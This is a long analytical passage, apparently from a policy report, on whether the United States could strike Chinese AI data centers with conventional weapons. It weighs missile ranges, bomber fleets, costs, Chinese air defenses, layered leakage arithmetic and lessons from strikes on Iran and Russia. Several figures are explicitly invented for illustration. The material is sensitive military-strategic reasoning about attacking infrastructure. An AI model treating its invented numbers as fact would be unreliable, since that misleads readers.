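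The Army planned to field the first battery in 2023. On November 30, 2026, Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the program: "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go." A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles, so in late 2026 the United States has, at most, about eight Dark Eagles ready to fire from land. The plan in the invented example, which uses nine weapons per site, would require more than that for a single data center. The Army intends to field two more batteries by fiscal 2028, according to *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

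Those eight missiles are already in demand elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reported that military officials asked in April 2026 to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. Strategic Command, the headquarters that also controls American nuclear weapons, has authority over the missile's use. It is also unclear what the missile would do to a large building. 19FortyFive reports that the Pentagon's testers still had incomplete data on its lethality in March 2026.

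The Navy's version, Conventional Prompt Strike, uses the same booster and glider. A ship could carry it to within 1,000 kilometers of China without any country's permission, but the system isn't ready. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that the Navy was 24 months behind in refitting its three Zumwalt-class destroyers for the missile. Flight tests from the ship have slipped from 2025 to 2027, and missile production is well below its goal. Each destroyer will have four launchers holding three missiles each, according to Militarnyi's *Destroyer Zumwalt Armed with Hypersonic Missiles to Set Sail*, so the three ships together would carry 36. The lengthened Virginia-class submarines are also supposed to carry the missile.

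### Stealth bombers and their tankers

The B-2 avoids the range limits of missiles by flying to the target. It can carry 40,000 pounds of weapons, far more than any missile delivers. Its weapons include ordinary guided bombs and the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which is meant for deeply buried targets. The Air Force has 20 B-2s, all based in Missouri. It used seven for the June 2025 strike on Iran and reportedly sent others as decoys, so one operation against a much weaker country occupied more than a third of the fleet.

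The B-2's successor is the B-21, a slightly smaller stealth bomber. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 and expects the first to arrive at a base in South Dakota by 2027. As of the end of 2026, the Air Force has test aircraft but no operational squadron.

Every bomber, stealthy or not, needs tankers, large aircraft that refuel others in flight, to reach China's interior from its base in the United States and return. Missouri is more than 11,000 kilometers from Ningxia, which makes the round trip more than 22,000 kilometers. Even the B-52, which can fly 8,800 miles (about 14,200 kilometers) without refueling, couldn't make the round trip of some 20,000 kilometers from its base in North Dakota to the seas off China. In April 2026 Air Force Global Strike Command reported that a B-21 had taken fuel from a KC-135, the old standard tanker.

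Tankers aren't stealthy and can't follow the bomber into China. If they stop 1,000 kilometers from the coast, a bomber headed 1,500 kilometers inland has to fly 5,000 kilometers before it can refuel again, which isn't far for an aircraft built to cross oceans. The bomber needs tankers mainly to cross the Pacific and return. A fighter carrying JASSMs, by contrast, has to refuel close to China to get there at all.

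The most useful tanker bases are the ones nearest China, but a large number of Chinese missiles can reach Okinawa, and the longer-range ones can reach Guam. The Air Force could fly tankers from Alaska or Hawaii, but they would burn more fuel on the way and have less to deliver. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force has practiced landing bombers at civilian airfields so that it has more places to operate from, and that some members of Congress want it to harden its bases in the region. Even with these measures, moving tankers closer to China would expose them to more missiles.

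### What is left for the far west

To hit a target 1,500 kilometers inland while keeping its ships and launchers at least 1,000 kilometers from the Chinese coast, the United States needs a weapon that can cover 2,500 kilometers. In late 2026, it has 20 B-2s and about eight Dark Eagles that can do this, but it can use the Dark Eagles only if an ally lets the Army place them within range of the target.

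Far more American weapons can reach a target 500 kilometers inland. From the same 1,000 kilometers offshore, the US could use every Tomahawk launcher in the fleet and, at somewhat greater risk, 120 older bombers. For the deeper target, range alone reduces the American arsenal from thousands of weapons to a couple of dozen aircraft and missiles, before accounting for Chinese radar or interceptors.

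A hundred B-21s would be five times today's stealth bomber fleet, and the Navy's hypersonic missiles could add dozens of long-range shots that don't require bases in another country. But most of these weapons will arrive in the 2030s, when the data centers will be bigger and probably more numerous.

### More bombers or more missiles?

American strategists disagree about which half of this arsenal to enlarge. One camp wants more penetrating aircraft. The official target for the B-21 is still 100, according to *100 B-21 Stealth Bomber Fleet Size Target Unchanged For Now* (Trevithick and Altman, February 2026). But in March the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that the country needs 145, according to 19FortyFive's *The Truth About B-21 Raider Bomber Procurement and the ‘145’ Figure*. Some outside experts want at least 200 stealth bombers. The 2028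 budget, due in spring 2027, is expected to include a new target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Set New Goal for B-21 Fleet Size*.

The other camp would rather buy standoff missiles and fire them from old bombers, ships and trucks. The budget shows this camp's influence. The Air Force plans to buy 3,967 more JASSMs through fiscal 2031 for over $9.5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force May More Than Triple JASSM/LRASM Buy Over FYDP*. The Army wants 4,500 Dark Eagles over the same period for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* puts the current price at roughly $39 million each and says that either the price must fall dramatically or the Army will have to revise its estimate.

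Advocates of bombers argue that they save money because a bomber can return and drop cheap bombs on later missions, whereas a missile can be used only once. Advocates of missiles reply that the bomber may not return. Published prices, with some invented numbers to fill the gaps, allow a rough test of these arguments.

The Air Force projects that a B-21 will cost about $700 million on average, in 2022 dollars. (Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* cites a higher figure, $89 billion in 2019 dollars for the first hundred, or $890 million each.) A JASSM missile costs about $2.5 million. If a guided bomb costs $50,000 and is as effective as a missile, a bomber that drops 16 per flight saves about $39 million each time compared with firing JASSMs, and recovers its price after 18 flights. If China shoots down more than one bomber in every 18 flights, or a little under 6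 percent, the missiles are cheaper.

This calculation leaves out fuel, tankers, crews, repairs and the cost of the aircraft that carry the missiles. More seriously, money is the wrong measure of losses. At the break-even rate, a fleet of 20 bombers flying ten missions each would lose about nine aircraft and their crews. No factory could replace the aircraft during the war, and the Air Force would presumably stop the missions long before losses reached that rate.

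For a single wave against targets near enough to the sea, missiles cost far less than bombers. The 270 weapons in the invented example would cost $675 million as JASSMs, slightly less than one B-21. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation* describes a planned purchase of simpler cruise missiles at about $218,000 each, which would widen the gap if they had the range. Bombers compare better in the far west, where JASSM can't reach and the alternative is Dark Eagle. Ninety Dark Eagles, the number that gave even odds of idling all thirty sites if nothing could intercept them, would cost $3.5 billion at the current price, enough to buy five reusable B-21s.

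These prices are per weapon, but the cost per target also depends on how many weapons fail. With the success rates invented earlier, 36 percent for an ordinary missile and 72 percent for one that always gets through, each success costs about $7 million with JASSM and $54 million with Dark Eagle. A large campus might need several successes, but that would still cost far less than the roughly $7 billion needed to build an average site in Epoch AI's data. The United States could afford to attack data centers with either kind of weapon, but it does not yet have enough of either for those farthest inland.

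## Getting through China's air and missile defenses

A weapon with the range to reach Guizhou or Gansu still has to get past China's integrated air and missile defense. In the hypothetical thirty-site example, half of the weapons got through. Nobody has published a credible figure for the real leakage rate, which would differ greatly between a cruise missile, a stealth bomber and a hypersonic glide weapon. But the physics and the main parts of the Chinese system are public knowledge.

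### The parts of the system

China's first warning of a ballistic missile or glider would probably come from its early-warning satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), cites a claim that these satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then track the missile from thousands of kilometers away. China built these systems mainly to detect a nuclear attack, but they would also detect a conventional missile.

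Bombers and cruise missiles give off far less heat, so China has to find them mostly by radar. Its skywave radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can probably detect aircraft between the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and the second, which includes Guam. These radars give only a rough position. Shorter-range radars on the ground and on aircraft such as the KJ-500 provide the precise tracks that missile crews and fighter pilots need. A larger radar aircraft, the KJ-3000, first flew in 2024. The Department of War says it is meant to identify and track advanced stealth aircraft.

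China's main long-range surface-to-air missile is the HQ-9. The Mitchell Institute's *HQ-9 Technical Data* gives it a range of 200 kilometers, or 300 for the newer HQ-9B, and describes a battery as eight launch trucks, a radar and a command post. The export version of the medium-range HQ-22 reaches 100 kilometers and can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. China has also unveiled the HQ-19, which is meant to stop ballistic missiles.

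An attacker would also face China's air force, which had 2,284 combat aircraft in 2025, up from 1,507 in 2012, according to the Pentagon's National Defense University (NDU Press, 2025). J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, expects it to have more fighters than the US Air Force by 2028, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Mitchell Institute Launches State-of-the-Art China Airpower Tracker*. Some of these fighters threaten the attacker long before it reaches the coast. The Department of War says the J-16, armed with the very long-range PL-17 missile, has a total reach of about 1,400 kilometers against valuable support aircraft. Tankers that turned back 1,000 kilometers from the coast, as in the earlier bomber example, would be within that range.

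Dedicated fiber-optic cables, which an attacker can't jam from the air, link the military's sites across the mainland. The chain of command is also simpler than the American one in one respect. China's air force operates all the long-range surface-to-air missiles as well as its fighters, as the Mitchell Institute's *Mapping Airpower Capabilities* notes, while in the United States the Army runs the Patriot batteries. *PLAA Combined Arms Brigade Air Defense Operations*, an unclassified American study of the Chinese army, judges that a joint commander probably controls the long-range missiles and fighters centrally, while army units with shorter-range weapons decide for themselves within set rules. How the two levels would divide targets is unknown.

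### Why low flight and stealth work

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round, so a radar on the ground can't detect something below its horizon. The distance to that horizon, in kilometers, is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in meters. The table applies this to a radar antenna 10 meters above the ground and to one on an aircraft at 9,000 meters.

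| Target | Horizon of ground radar (km) | Horizon of airborne radar (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missile at 50 m | 42 | 420 |
| Aircraft at 10,000 m | 425 | 800 |
| Glider at 40,000 m | 840 | 1,210 |

These are upper limits. Hills shorten them, and a radar may not be powerful enough to detect a small target that far away.

A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers the 42 kilometers from the horizon to a ground battery in under three minutes. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile, and fire. A bomber flying at the same speed but at high altitude would be above the horizon for nearly half an hour. The HQ-9B's 300-kilometer range is therefore useful against high-flying aircraft, but of little use against a missile that stays below the horizon until it is 42 kilometers away. A radar aircraft largely solves this problem for the defender by looking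 down from above, but it has to be in the air when the attack comes and has to pick out a small moving object against the ground.

Stealth shortens the range at which radar can detect an aircraft. A radar's signal spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. That strength is also proportional to the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much signal the target reflects. Detection range therefore varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, and designers have to cut the cross-section sixteenfold to halve the range. If they cut it ten-thousandfold, a radar that can detect an ordinary bomber at 400 kilometers will detect the stealthy one at 40.

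Radars can still detect the bomber, but only at shorter range, which leaves gaps in their coverage. If two radars are 600 kilometers apart, their coverage overlaps when each has a range of 400 kilometers, but a range of 40 kilometers leaves a 520-kilometer gap.

The cross-section varies, however, with the radar's viewing angle and wavelength. Stealth shaping works best against the short waves that missile batteries use for aiming. Long-wave radars can detect a stealthy aircraft from farther away, but they usually cannot locate it precisely enough to guide a missile to it. China has invested heavily in long-wave radars. The Department of War reports that in 2024 China added a counter-stealth radar to an island outpost in the South China Sea, having already built similar ones on Hainan and on another reef. China would use these radars mainly to direct fighters and radar aircraft to the approximate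 area to search.

JASSM is stealthy and can fly low. A ground radar can detect it only within the radar horizon or the range that the missile's radar cross-section allows, whichever is shorter.

### Leakage through several layers

A missile on its way to a data center may have to pass fighters, then long-range batteries, then short-range defenses around the site. If each layer acts independently, the leakage rate is the product of the shares that the layers miss. Suppose that fighters stop 30 percent of the missiles, long-range batteries stop 40 percent of those that remain, and the defenses at the site stop half of the rest. The leakage rate is then

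0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

No layer stops more than half of the missiles that reach it, but only about 21 percent get through all the layers. These values are as invented as the original 50 percent, but they show how several mediocre layers can together stop most missiles. If 21 percent get through instead of 50, and the other steps are unchanged, a single weapon's chance of idling a site drops from 36 to about 15 percent. The attacker then needs about 24 weapons per site instead of nine for the same effect, or 720 for thirty sites.

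The formula leaves out many factors, most of which favor a large attack over a small one. The most important is saturation. An HQ-9 battery has about 32 missiles ready to fire. If its crew fires two at each target, it can engage 16 targets before it reloads, and the seventeenth gets through however good the missiles are. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, a pair misses a quarter of the time. Of 24 cruise missiles arriving together, four of the first 16 get through, as do the other eight. Half the salvo survives, compared with a quarter under the formula. Decoys also use up interceptors, and they cost less than real missiles.

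Jamming reduces the chance of detection in every layer at once, as would the loss of a command post or a software fault that all the batteries share. If there is one chance in ten that such a failure disables the whole defense, the average leakage rate in the example rises from 21 to 29 percent. The attacker would have a nine-in-ten chance of 21 percent leakage and a one-in-ten chance of 100 percent, and would have to decide whether to start a war without knowing which it would get.

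Defenders also adapt. Writing about Chinese plans to destroy Taiwan's air defenses, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, draws the lesson from Ukraine that planners cannot fully work out in advance how to suppress air defenses, because defenders respond by moving, deceiving and switching off their radars. American planners would face the same difficulty over China. *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that crews can set up or pack away modern surface-to-air missile systems in minutes, so a month-old satellite image may show a battery that has since moved.

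### Are the defenses thinner inland?

China's air and missile defenses are probably stronger, on average, near the east coast than inland. RUSI says China is building its integrated system within the first island chain, and the Department of War says China's military focus is currently there. A government preparing for a war over Taiwan would naturally put its best radars, batteries and fighters near the east coast.

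China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. Ignoring overlaps, 34 HQ-9B batteries could cover that area against high-flying aircraft, but it would take about 1,700 to cover it against cruise missiles flying at 50 meters, because the radar horizon at that height is only 42 kilometers. No country can afford that many, so a defender puts its batteries around the places it cares about most and relies on aircraft to watch the space between them. About 17 airborne radars could in theory cover the whole country against low-flying missiles, but keeping 17 in the air around the clock would take several times as many aircraft, and the air force would want most of them over the coast.

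Some parts of China's interior are probably better defended than the average. The interior contains some of the things China most wants to protect, including fields of nuclear missile silos in Gansu, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, and China's western border faces India, a rival. Ayoush (2026), in *China's Air Shield Opposite Ladakh*, used satellite images to map Chinese surface-to-air missiles near India and concluded that they look more like the beginnings of a regional network than isolated batteries. None of this shows that China is defending its data centers, and those batteries are a long way from most of them. But the batteries are mobile, so once Beijing took the threat to its computing hubs seriously, it could move some there in days, though this would weaken the defense of whatever they had been protecting.

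The long flight over land also makes up for some of the thinness of the defenses. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour needs about 40 minutes to get from the coast to Guizhou and just over an hour to reach Gansu, and fighters can hunt for it the whole way. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding and destroying it in each ten minutes (another invented figure), about 66 percent of the missiles reach Guizhou and only 51 percent reach Gansu. Planners can route missiles around the defenses they know about, but a Tomahawk bound for the western hubs has little range to spare for detours.

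A bomber attacking a target 1,500 kilometers inland would spend more than three hours over China and would have to survive the flight both in and out. In the earlier cost comparison, bombers stopped being cheaper than missiles at a loss rate of a little under 6 percent per flight. Staying below that rate requires about a 97 percent chance of survival each way. Stealth may well be good enough for that on the first night, when the defenders are least prepared, but on later nights they would know roughly what was coming and which regions it was heading for.

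### Hypersonic weapons

A hypersonic glide weapon is easier to detect than a low cruise missile, and much harder to stop. At an altitude of 40 kilometers it comes above a ground radar's horizon 840 kilometers away, as against 42 for the cruise missile. Even at a mile a second, that leaves nearly nine minutes, or about three times as long. (A faster glider would shorten the time, but satellites might already have reported the launch.)

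Most of the defenses can't use the warning, however, because the glider flies too high for them. It passes over the fighters and over the coastal HQ-9 batteries, which have a maximum altitude of 20 kilometers. It can be stopped only by a defense near the target as it descends, or by a specialized interceptor that can reach it higher up. In the invented example, this removes the first two factors from the product. If a defense at the site could still stop half of the gliders, the leakage rate would be 50 percent instead of 21 percent. With no suitable defense at the site, it would be 100 percent.

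The HQ-19 is the best candidate for filling that gap, though the Department of War credits it only with "potential" for intercepting hypersonic gliders. China would presumably deploy the first batteries around its leaders and nuclear forces rather than its data centers. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that nobody can defend a data center from hypersonic missiles is therefore probably still close to true for most Chinese sites in late 2026. This vulnerability matters less than it seems to, because the United States has only about eight Dark Eagle missiles to fire.

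Early detection also creates a risk that China will mistake a conventional strike for an attack on its nuclear forces and respond with nuclear weapons. The Department of War reports that China is working towards launching its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, and has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to this. Two of the four western computing hubs are in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which also have silo fields. Chinese officers watching gliders head for either region would have minutes to decide what they were aimed at, and could not tell from radar whether the warheads were nuclear.

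### How Chinese-made defenses have done in combat

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence on how well its air defenses work comes from countries that bought them. The most useful case is Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China and had both HQ-9s and medium-range Chinese air defense missiles when it fought India for four days in May 2025. Indian missiles and drones hit targets across the country, including several air bases, and satellite images confirmed some of the damage. The Indian government said its air force had jammed and bypassed the Chinese-supplied defenses and completed its mission in 23 minutes. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of drones, but it failed to protect the bases.

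Chinese-made fighters did much better in the same war. Pakistan had received 20 J-10Cs by that month, the only ones China has exported, according to the Department of War. Its pilots used them with Chinese long-range missiles to shoot down Indian aircraft, reportedly including at least one French-built Rafale. India later admitted losses without giving a number. Fighters are a very large part of China's air defense, so headlines such as Straight Arrow's *In Pakistan, then Iran, Chinese air defense looks like a paper tiger* reflect only part of the evidence.

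The evidence from Venezuela and Iran is less clear. News Bharati's *Pakistan, Venezuela, and Now Iran* asserts that Venezuela's Chinese JY-27A radar, which its makers advertise as able to detect stealth aircraft, failed to identify any of about 150 aircraft in the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The outlet is Indian and hostile to Chinese arms, and its account doesn't establish whether the radar was jammed, broken or switched off. Iran had some Chinese equipment when the United States and Israel attacked it in 2026, but how much, and whether it included HQ-9s, is disputed.

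These cases are a weak guide to how China would defend itself. Exporters often sell simplified versions of their systems, though the claim that exported HQ-9s are much worse than China's own is mostly presumption. The bigger difference is that Pakistan and Venezuela bought batteries and radars, while China also has early-warning satellites, its own radar aircraft, a national cable network and a fighter force many times larger than either country's. Missiles would also have to fly farther over China. India's supersonic BrahMos missiles needed only a few minutes to reach air bases near the border, while a subsonic Tomahawk would spend most of an hour over China.

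Still, the Pakistani case should slightly lower estimates of how well China's ground-based air-defense missiles would work. The horizon limits how far away Chinese ground radars can detect low-flying targets, just as it does for Pakistani ones, and the United States is better at jamming than India.

### How good would the defense be?

Analysts who doubt the Chinese military's ability to fight mostly cite problems with its people and organization rather than its equipment. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, published by RAND, Heath (2025) argues that the military exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and that China has yet to show it can turn impressive weapons into fighting ability. John Culver, a former CIA analyst quoted by Straight Arrow, says that the force "looks highly capable on paper" but that its ability to run large joint operations is unproven.

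In *Peace Disease*, a November 2026 study by the think tank CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman describe a Chinese command system that pairs each commander with a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. They also point to purges of senior officers, falsified training records and defective equipment, and they expect Chinese forces to have trouble with "dynamic targeting", meaning quick attacks on unplanned targets. The study draws partly on interviews with officers from six countries and territories who have dealt directly with Chinese forces.

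Some of these weaknesses would matter less over China's own territory, because defending the interior requires less supply of distant forces and less coordination between services, two of the problems Jones and colleagues describe. Others would matter more, since nearly every target in air defense is unplanned and a crew that waits for permission loses much of its three minutes. Corruption could also leave a whole batch of interceptors faulty, a kind of shared failure that the leakage formula doesn't account for.

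The case that an attacker would struggle rests on the size of China's forces and their continuing improvement. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities*, finds that China keeps adding to and upgrading its air defenses and fighters. Jones and colleagues agree that China has improved almost across the board. Heath himself notes that Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on the Americans in simulated wars over Taiwan. Inexperienced forces also improve during a war. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* cites Ukrainian reports that Russian fighters and missile batteries have worked together noticeably better since early 2024, after two years of fighting.

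The optimists' case is stronger for a first attack than for a long campaign. A small surprise attack with stealth aircraft or gliders would have a reasonable chance of reaching one site in the interior. In a long campaign, the defenders would learn from the earlier attacks, unless the United States disrupted their defenses first. Jones and colleagues recommend that in wartime American forces attack China's military networks with cyberattacks, jamming and standoff weapons. That might greatly increase the share of weapons that get through, but the United States could no longer describe the operation as a limited strike on a data center.

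## What the strikes on Iran and Russia show about defended airspace

Since October 2024, Israel and the United States have attacked Iran from the air in several campaigns, and Ukraine has sent thousands of drones deep into Russia. These wars are the best recent tests of whether a large country can keep conventional weapons out of its airspace, and data from them can replace a few of the invented numbers above. Neither closely resembles an American attack on China, because Iran's defenses were much weaker than China's, and Ukraine has no stealth bombers and few large missiles.

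### October 2024: the first round against Iran

On October 26, 2024, Israel sent more than 100 aircraft against Iran in retaliation for an Iranian missile attack earlier that month. They flew more than 2,000 kilometers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). *Israel Strikes Iran in Retaliation*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes three waves against targets in three western provinces. The jets released ballistic missiles while still over Iraq, so they did not have to fly over Iranian air defense batteries. PISM says the jets crossed Jordan and Carnegie says they avoided it, but nobody along the route stopped them.

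Iran's best air defense weapon was the Russian-made S-300. Iran had four of these systems, and Israel had hit one earlier in the year. Unnamed American and Israeli officials said the October attack knocked out the other three, according to The War Zone's *Israeli Strikes Knocked Out All Of Iran’s S-300 Air Defense Systems*. RUSI's *Operation Days of Repentance* described significant damage to the air defenses but treated the loss of every S-300 as speculation. A few days later, *New evidence shows widespread destruction of Iran's air defences* (Harding, 2024) reported satellite evidence of wrecked radars and missile systems that would take months to repair.

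A year later, the Israeli military said these strikes had given it an advantage in its next campaign, according to Iran International's *Israel says 2024 attacks on Iran paved way for June conflict* (2025).

### June 2025: twelve days and one American raid

Israel began compiling a detailed list of Iranian military targets in November 2024, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. It began striking them at about 3 a.m. on June 13, 2025. The opening strikes killed the commanders of Iran's air defense and missile forces, while drones and missiles hidden inside Iran attacked air defense sites from close by. About 200 fighters took part in the initial attacks, using more than 330 weapons on more than 100 targets. They had reportedly flown five waves by 6:25 a.m., according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026).

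The killings mattered because Iran ran its air defenses centrally, and CSIS thinks the loss of the commanders probably paralyzed decisions at the top. On the second night, more than 70 Israeli fighters spent about two and a half hours over Tehran, 1,500 kilometers from Israel. On June 15, Israel hit a tanker aircraft in Mashhad, 2,300 kilometers away. On the fourth day, Israel announced that it had air superiority, meaning it could operate without much Iranian interference. JINSA's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* cites an Israeli military figure of about 1,500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) by the end of the war. Israel lost no crewed aircraft, and one Israeli navigator claims that Iran never fired a surface-to-air missile.

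Iran's equipment explains much of this. Its fighters were American models built before the 1979 revolution, and they did not join the battle. Its air defenses combined Iranian, Soviet and Russian systems that did not work well together. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Air and Missile Defenses in the June 2025 Israel-Iran War* (2025) discusses an analysis of the command system at Natanz, one of Iran's most important nuclear sites. If that system was typical, attackers could easily overwhelm the whole network, especially with stealth aircraft.

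The United States joined in on June 22 by raiding Iran's nuclear sites. Seven B-2s flew 18 hours from Missouri, refueling several times, and dropped 14 of the largest penetrating bombs on two of the sites. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at a third. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for enemy fighters and missile batteries. WWBL, an American radio station, reported that the operation used more than 125 aircraft, or about 17 others for each B-2. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said no Iranian fighters took off and the missile crews apparently never saw the bombers.

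The American B-2 strike on Iran is the closest precedent for an American strike on a few sites deep inside China, and it succeeded. But the bombers arrived on the tenth day of an Israeli campaign that had been destroying Iran's radars and missile batteries since the first hour, so the strike doesn't show how well stealth alone would have protected them.

American officials disagreed about what the raid had achieved. President Trump said it had "obliterated" the nuclear program. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a delay of only a few months (Fortune, 2025). Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists later estimates of "many years" from Israel's atomic energy commission and one to two years from the Pentagon. Damage to buried halls is hard to judge from above. An attacker could photograph a ruined data center more easily, but might still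 not know how many chips had survived.

### The 2026 campaign

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time hoping to bring down its government. *Fury from the Skies*, from the French think tank Ifri, counts nearly 19,000 sorties and some 24,000 targets in the 40 days before a ceasefire on April 8. The two governments' own figures, given in the United Service Institution of India's *Joint Air Campaigns*, add up to about 15,900 sorties and 21,500 targets.

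The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and then 300 to 500 a day, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Once they had weakened the defenses, they could fly closer and switch from expensive missiles to cheaper guided bombs. Advocates of bombers are counting on the same sequence.

Losses of crewed aircraft over Iran were very low. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, but 45 were MQ-9s, which are large, slow drones, and several others were lost or damaged in accidents or by friendly fire. Before the ceasefire, Iran seems to have shot down two crewed combat planes, an F-15E and an A-10, and damaged an F-35. The United States flew about 10,200 sorties in that period. Even if only one in ten entered Iranian airspace, the loss rate was about 0.2 percent,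 far below the roughly 6 percent at which bombers stopped being cheaper than missiles in the earlier calculation.

Analysts disagree about how much of Iran's airspace the attackers controlled. Just Security credited the United States with air supremacy, which is stronger than superiority and means that the enemy can hardly interfere. Ifri says the attackers could not achieve full supremacy, even though two earlier campaigns had damaged Iran's defenses. It describes a "conditional superiority" that held only at some altitudes and only while the attackers kept suppressing the defenses. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) puts the altitude boundary at around 20,000 feet and limits the superiority to large parts of southern and western Iran. According to The War Zone, eastern Iran remained largely untouched and more dangerous to fly over.

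Ifri's description fits the evidence better. The loss of 45 MQ-9s is hard to reconcile with air supremacy, as is the damage that Iranian ground fire reportedly did to an F-35 in March. But a cruise missile or a B-2 can reach a data center with much less than air supremacy.

The official damage claims looked less credible as time passed. On the day of the ceasefire, Caine said American forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems and struck more than 1,500 air defense targets (DefenseScoop 2026). He also listed hundreds of storage sites for missiles and drones and said all of these systems were gone. Five weeks later, the New York Times reported that classified American assessments had found nearly the opposite about the missiles. According to Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*, Iran still had about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and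 its prewar missiles, and about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working.

Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told lawmakers that it had degraded Iran's missile, drone and naval industry by 90 percent, according to the U.S. Department of War. That could still be true, since the figure describes factories rather than stockpiles. The assessments the Times described did not cover air defenses, but Iran reportedly shot down at least two more American drones in September, so some of its air defenses had survived or returned to service.

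Some American strikes resumed within weeks of the ceasefire. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a renewed campaign that paused in late July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported another round of American strikes and Iranian missiles at the start of September. On December 3 the United States was relying mainly on a naval blockade, and Iran was still claiming that ships were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Although the attackers could get through Iran's defenses almost at will, they had still not got what they wanted from Iran after nine months.

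### Ukraine's attacks inside Russia

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia are the main case of a sustained conventional campaign against a nuclear power's homeland. Ukraine began attacking Russian oil refineries systematically in early 2024, mostly with one-way attack drones it builds itself, and it has also hit arms plants, ammunition depots and airfields. In April 2024, a drone converted from a light aircraft struck an industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds attack drones, about 1,200 kilometers from Ukraine. In October 2025, drones reached a refinery in Tyumen, in western Siberia, about 2,000 kilometers away. Ukraine has also fired British cruise missiles and American ballistic missiles into Russia, but these have shorter ranges and it has had far fewer of them.

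Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian governments can reliably calculate the leakage rate, the share of drones that get through air defenses. Russia's defense ministry announces how many drones it shot down each night, often more than a hundred, but not how many it missed. Ukraine publicizes its hits but rarely says how many drones it launched.

The distances still allow a rough inference. A drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour needs ten hours to cover 2,000 kilometers. The previous section assumed that fighters had a 10 percent chance of stopping a cruise missile in each ten minutes over China. If Russia had stopped drones at that rate, only about one in 500 would have survived the trip, and Ukraine would probably not have kept launching them. If one in ten survived, which is also an invented figure, the chance of losing a drone in each ten minutes would average just under 4 percent.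 At that rate, about 86 percent of subsonic cruise missiles would survive the flight from China's coast to Guizhou and 78 percent the flight to Gansu, not counting losses to defenses around the target. The 10 percent assumption gave 66 and 51 percent.

Drone strikes on Russia aren't an exact comparison for missile strikes on China. Russia is nearly twice the size of China and leaves more of its territory thinly watched, so the interception rate over China may well be higher. On the other hand, a drone that takes ten hours to arrive gives the defender far more time to react than a missile that takes one. Drones also fly low, so the horizon hides them from ground radars, as it does cruise missiles.

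Ukrainian drones that reached their targets did not always achieve much. Most carry warheads of tens of kilograms, compared with about 450 kilograms on a Tomahawk. By press estimates, attacks in August 2025 temporarily idled roughly a sixth of Russia's refining capacity. Output fell by much less because refineries had spare capacity and repaired many of the damaged units within weeks, and Ukraine had to keep striking the same plants.

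Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, even after Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar for detecting nuclear missiles in May 2024. This is some evidence that a nuclear power can absorb many conventional strikes on its territory without using its nuclear weapons. But China might react differently to American strikes. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, was already under invasion, and escalated gradually from very small attacks, while an American attack on Chinese data centers might begin with the largest salvo of the war.

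### What carries over to China

Distance inland alone does not put any of China's computing hubs out of reach. The table compares how far earlier strikes reached into the defender's territory with how far inland the Chinese hubs are. The Iranian distances start at the Iraqi border because Israel's aircraft came from the west.

| Place | Who struck it | Distance inside the border or coast (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
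| Tehran | Israel, 2025 | 500 |
| Guizhou | nobody | 600 |
| Ningxia | nobody | 1,100 |
| Mashhad | Israel, 2025 | 1,200 |
| Tatarstan | Ukraine, 2024 | 1,200 |
| Tyumen | Ukraine, 2025 | 2,000 |

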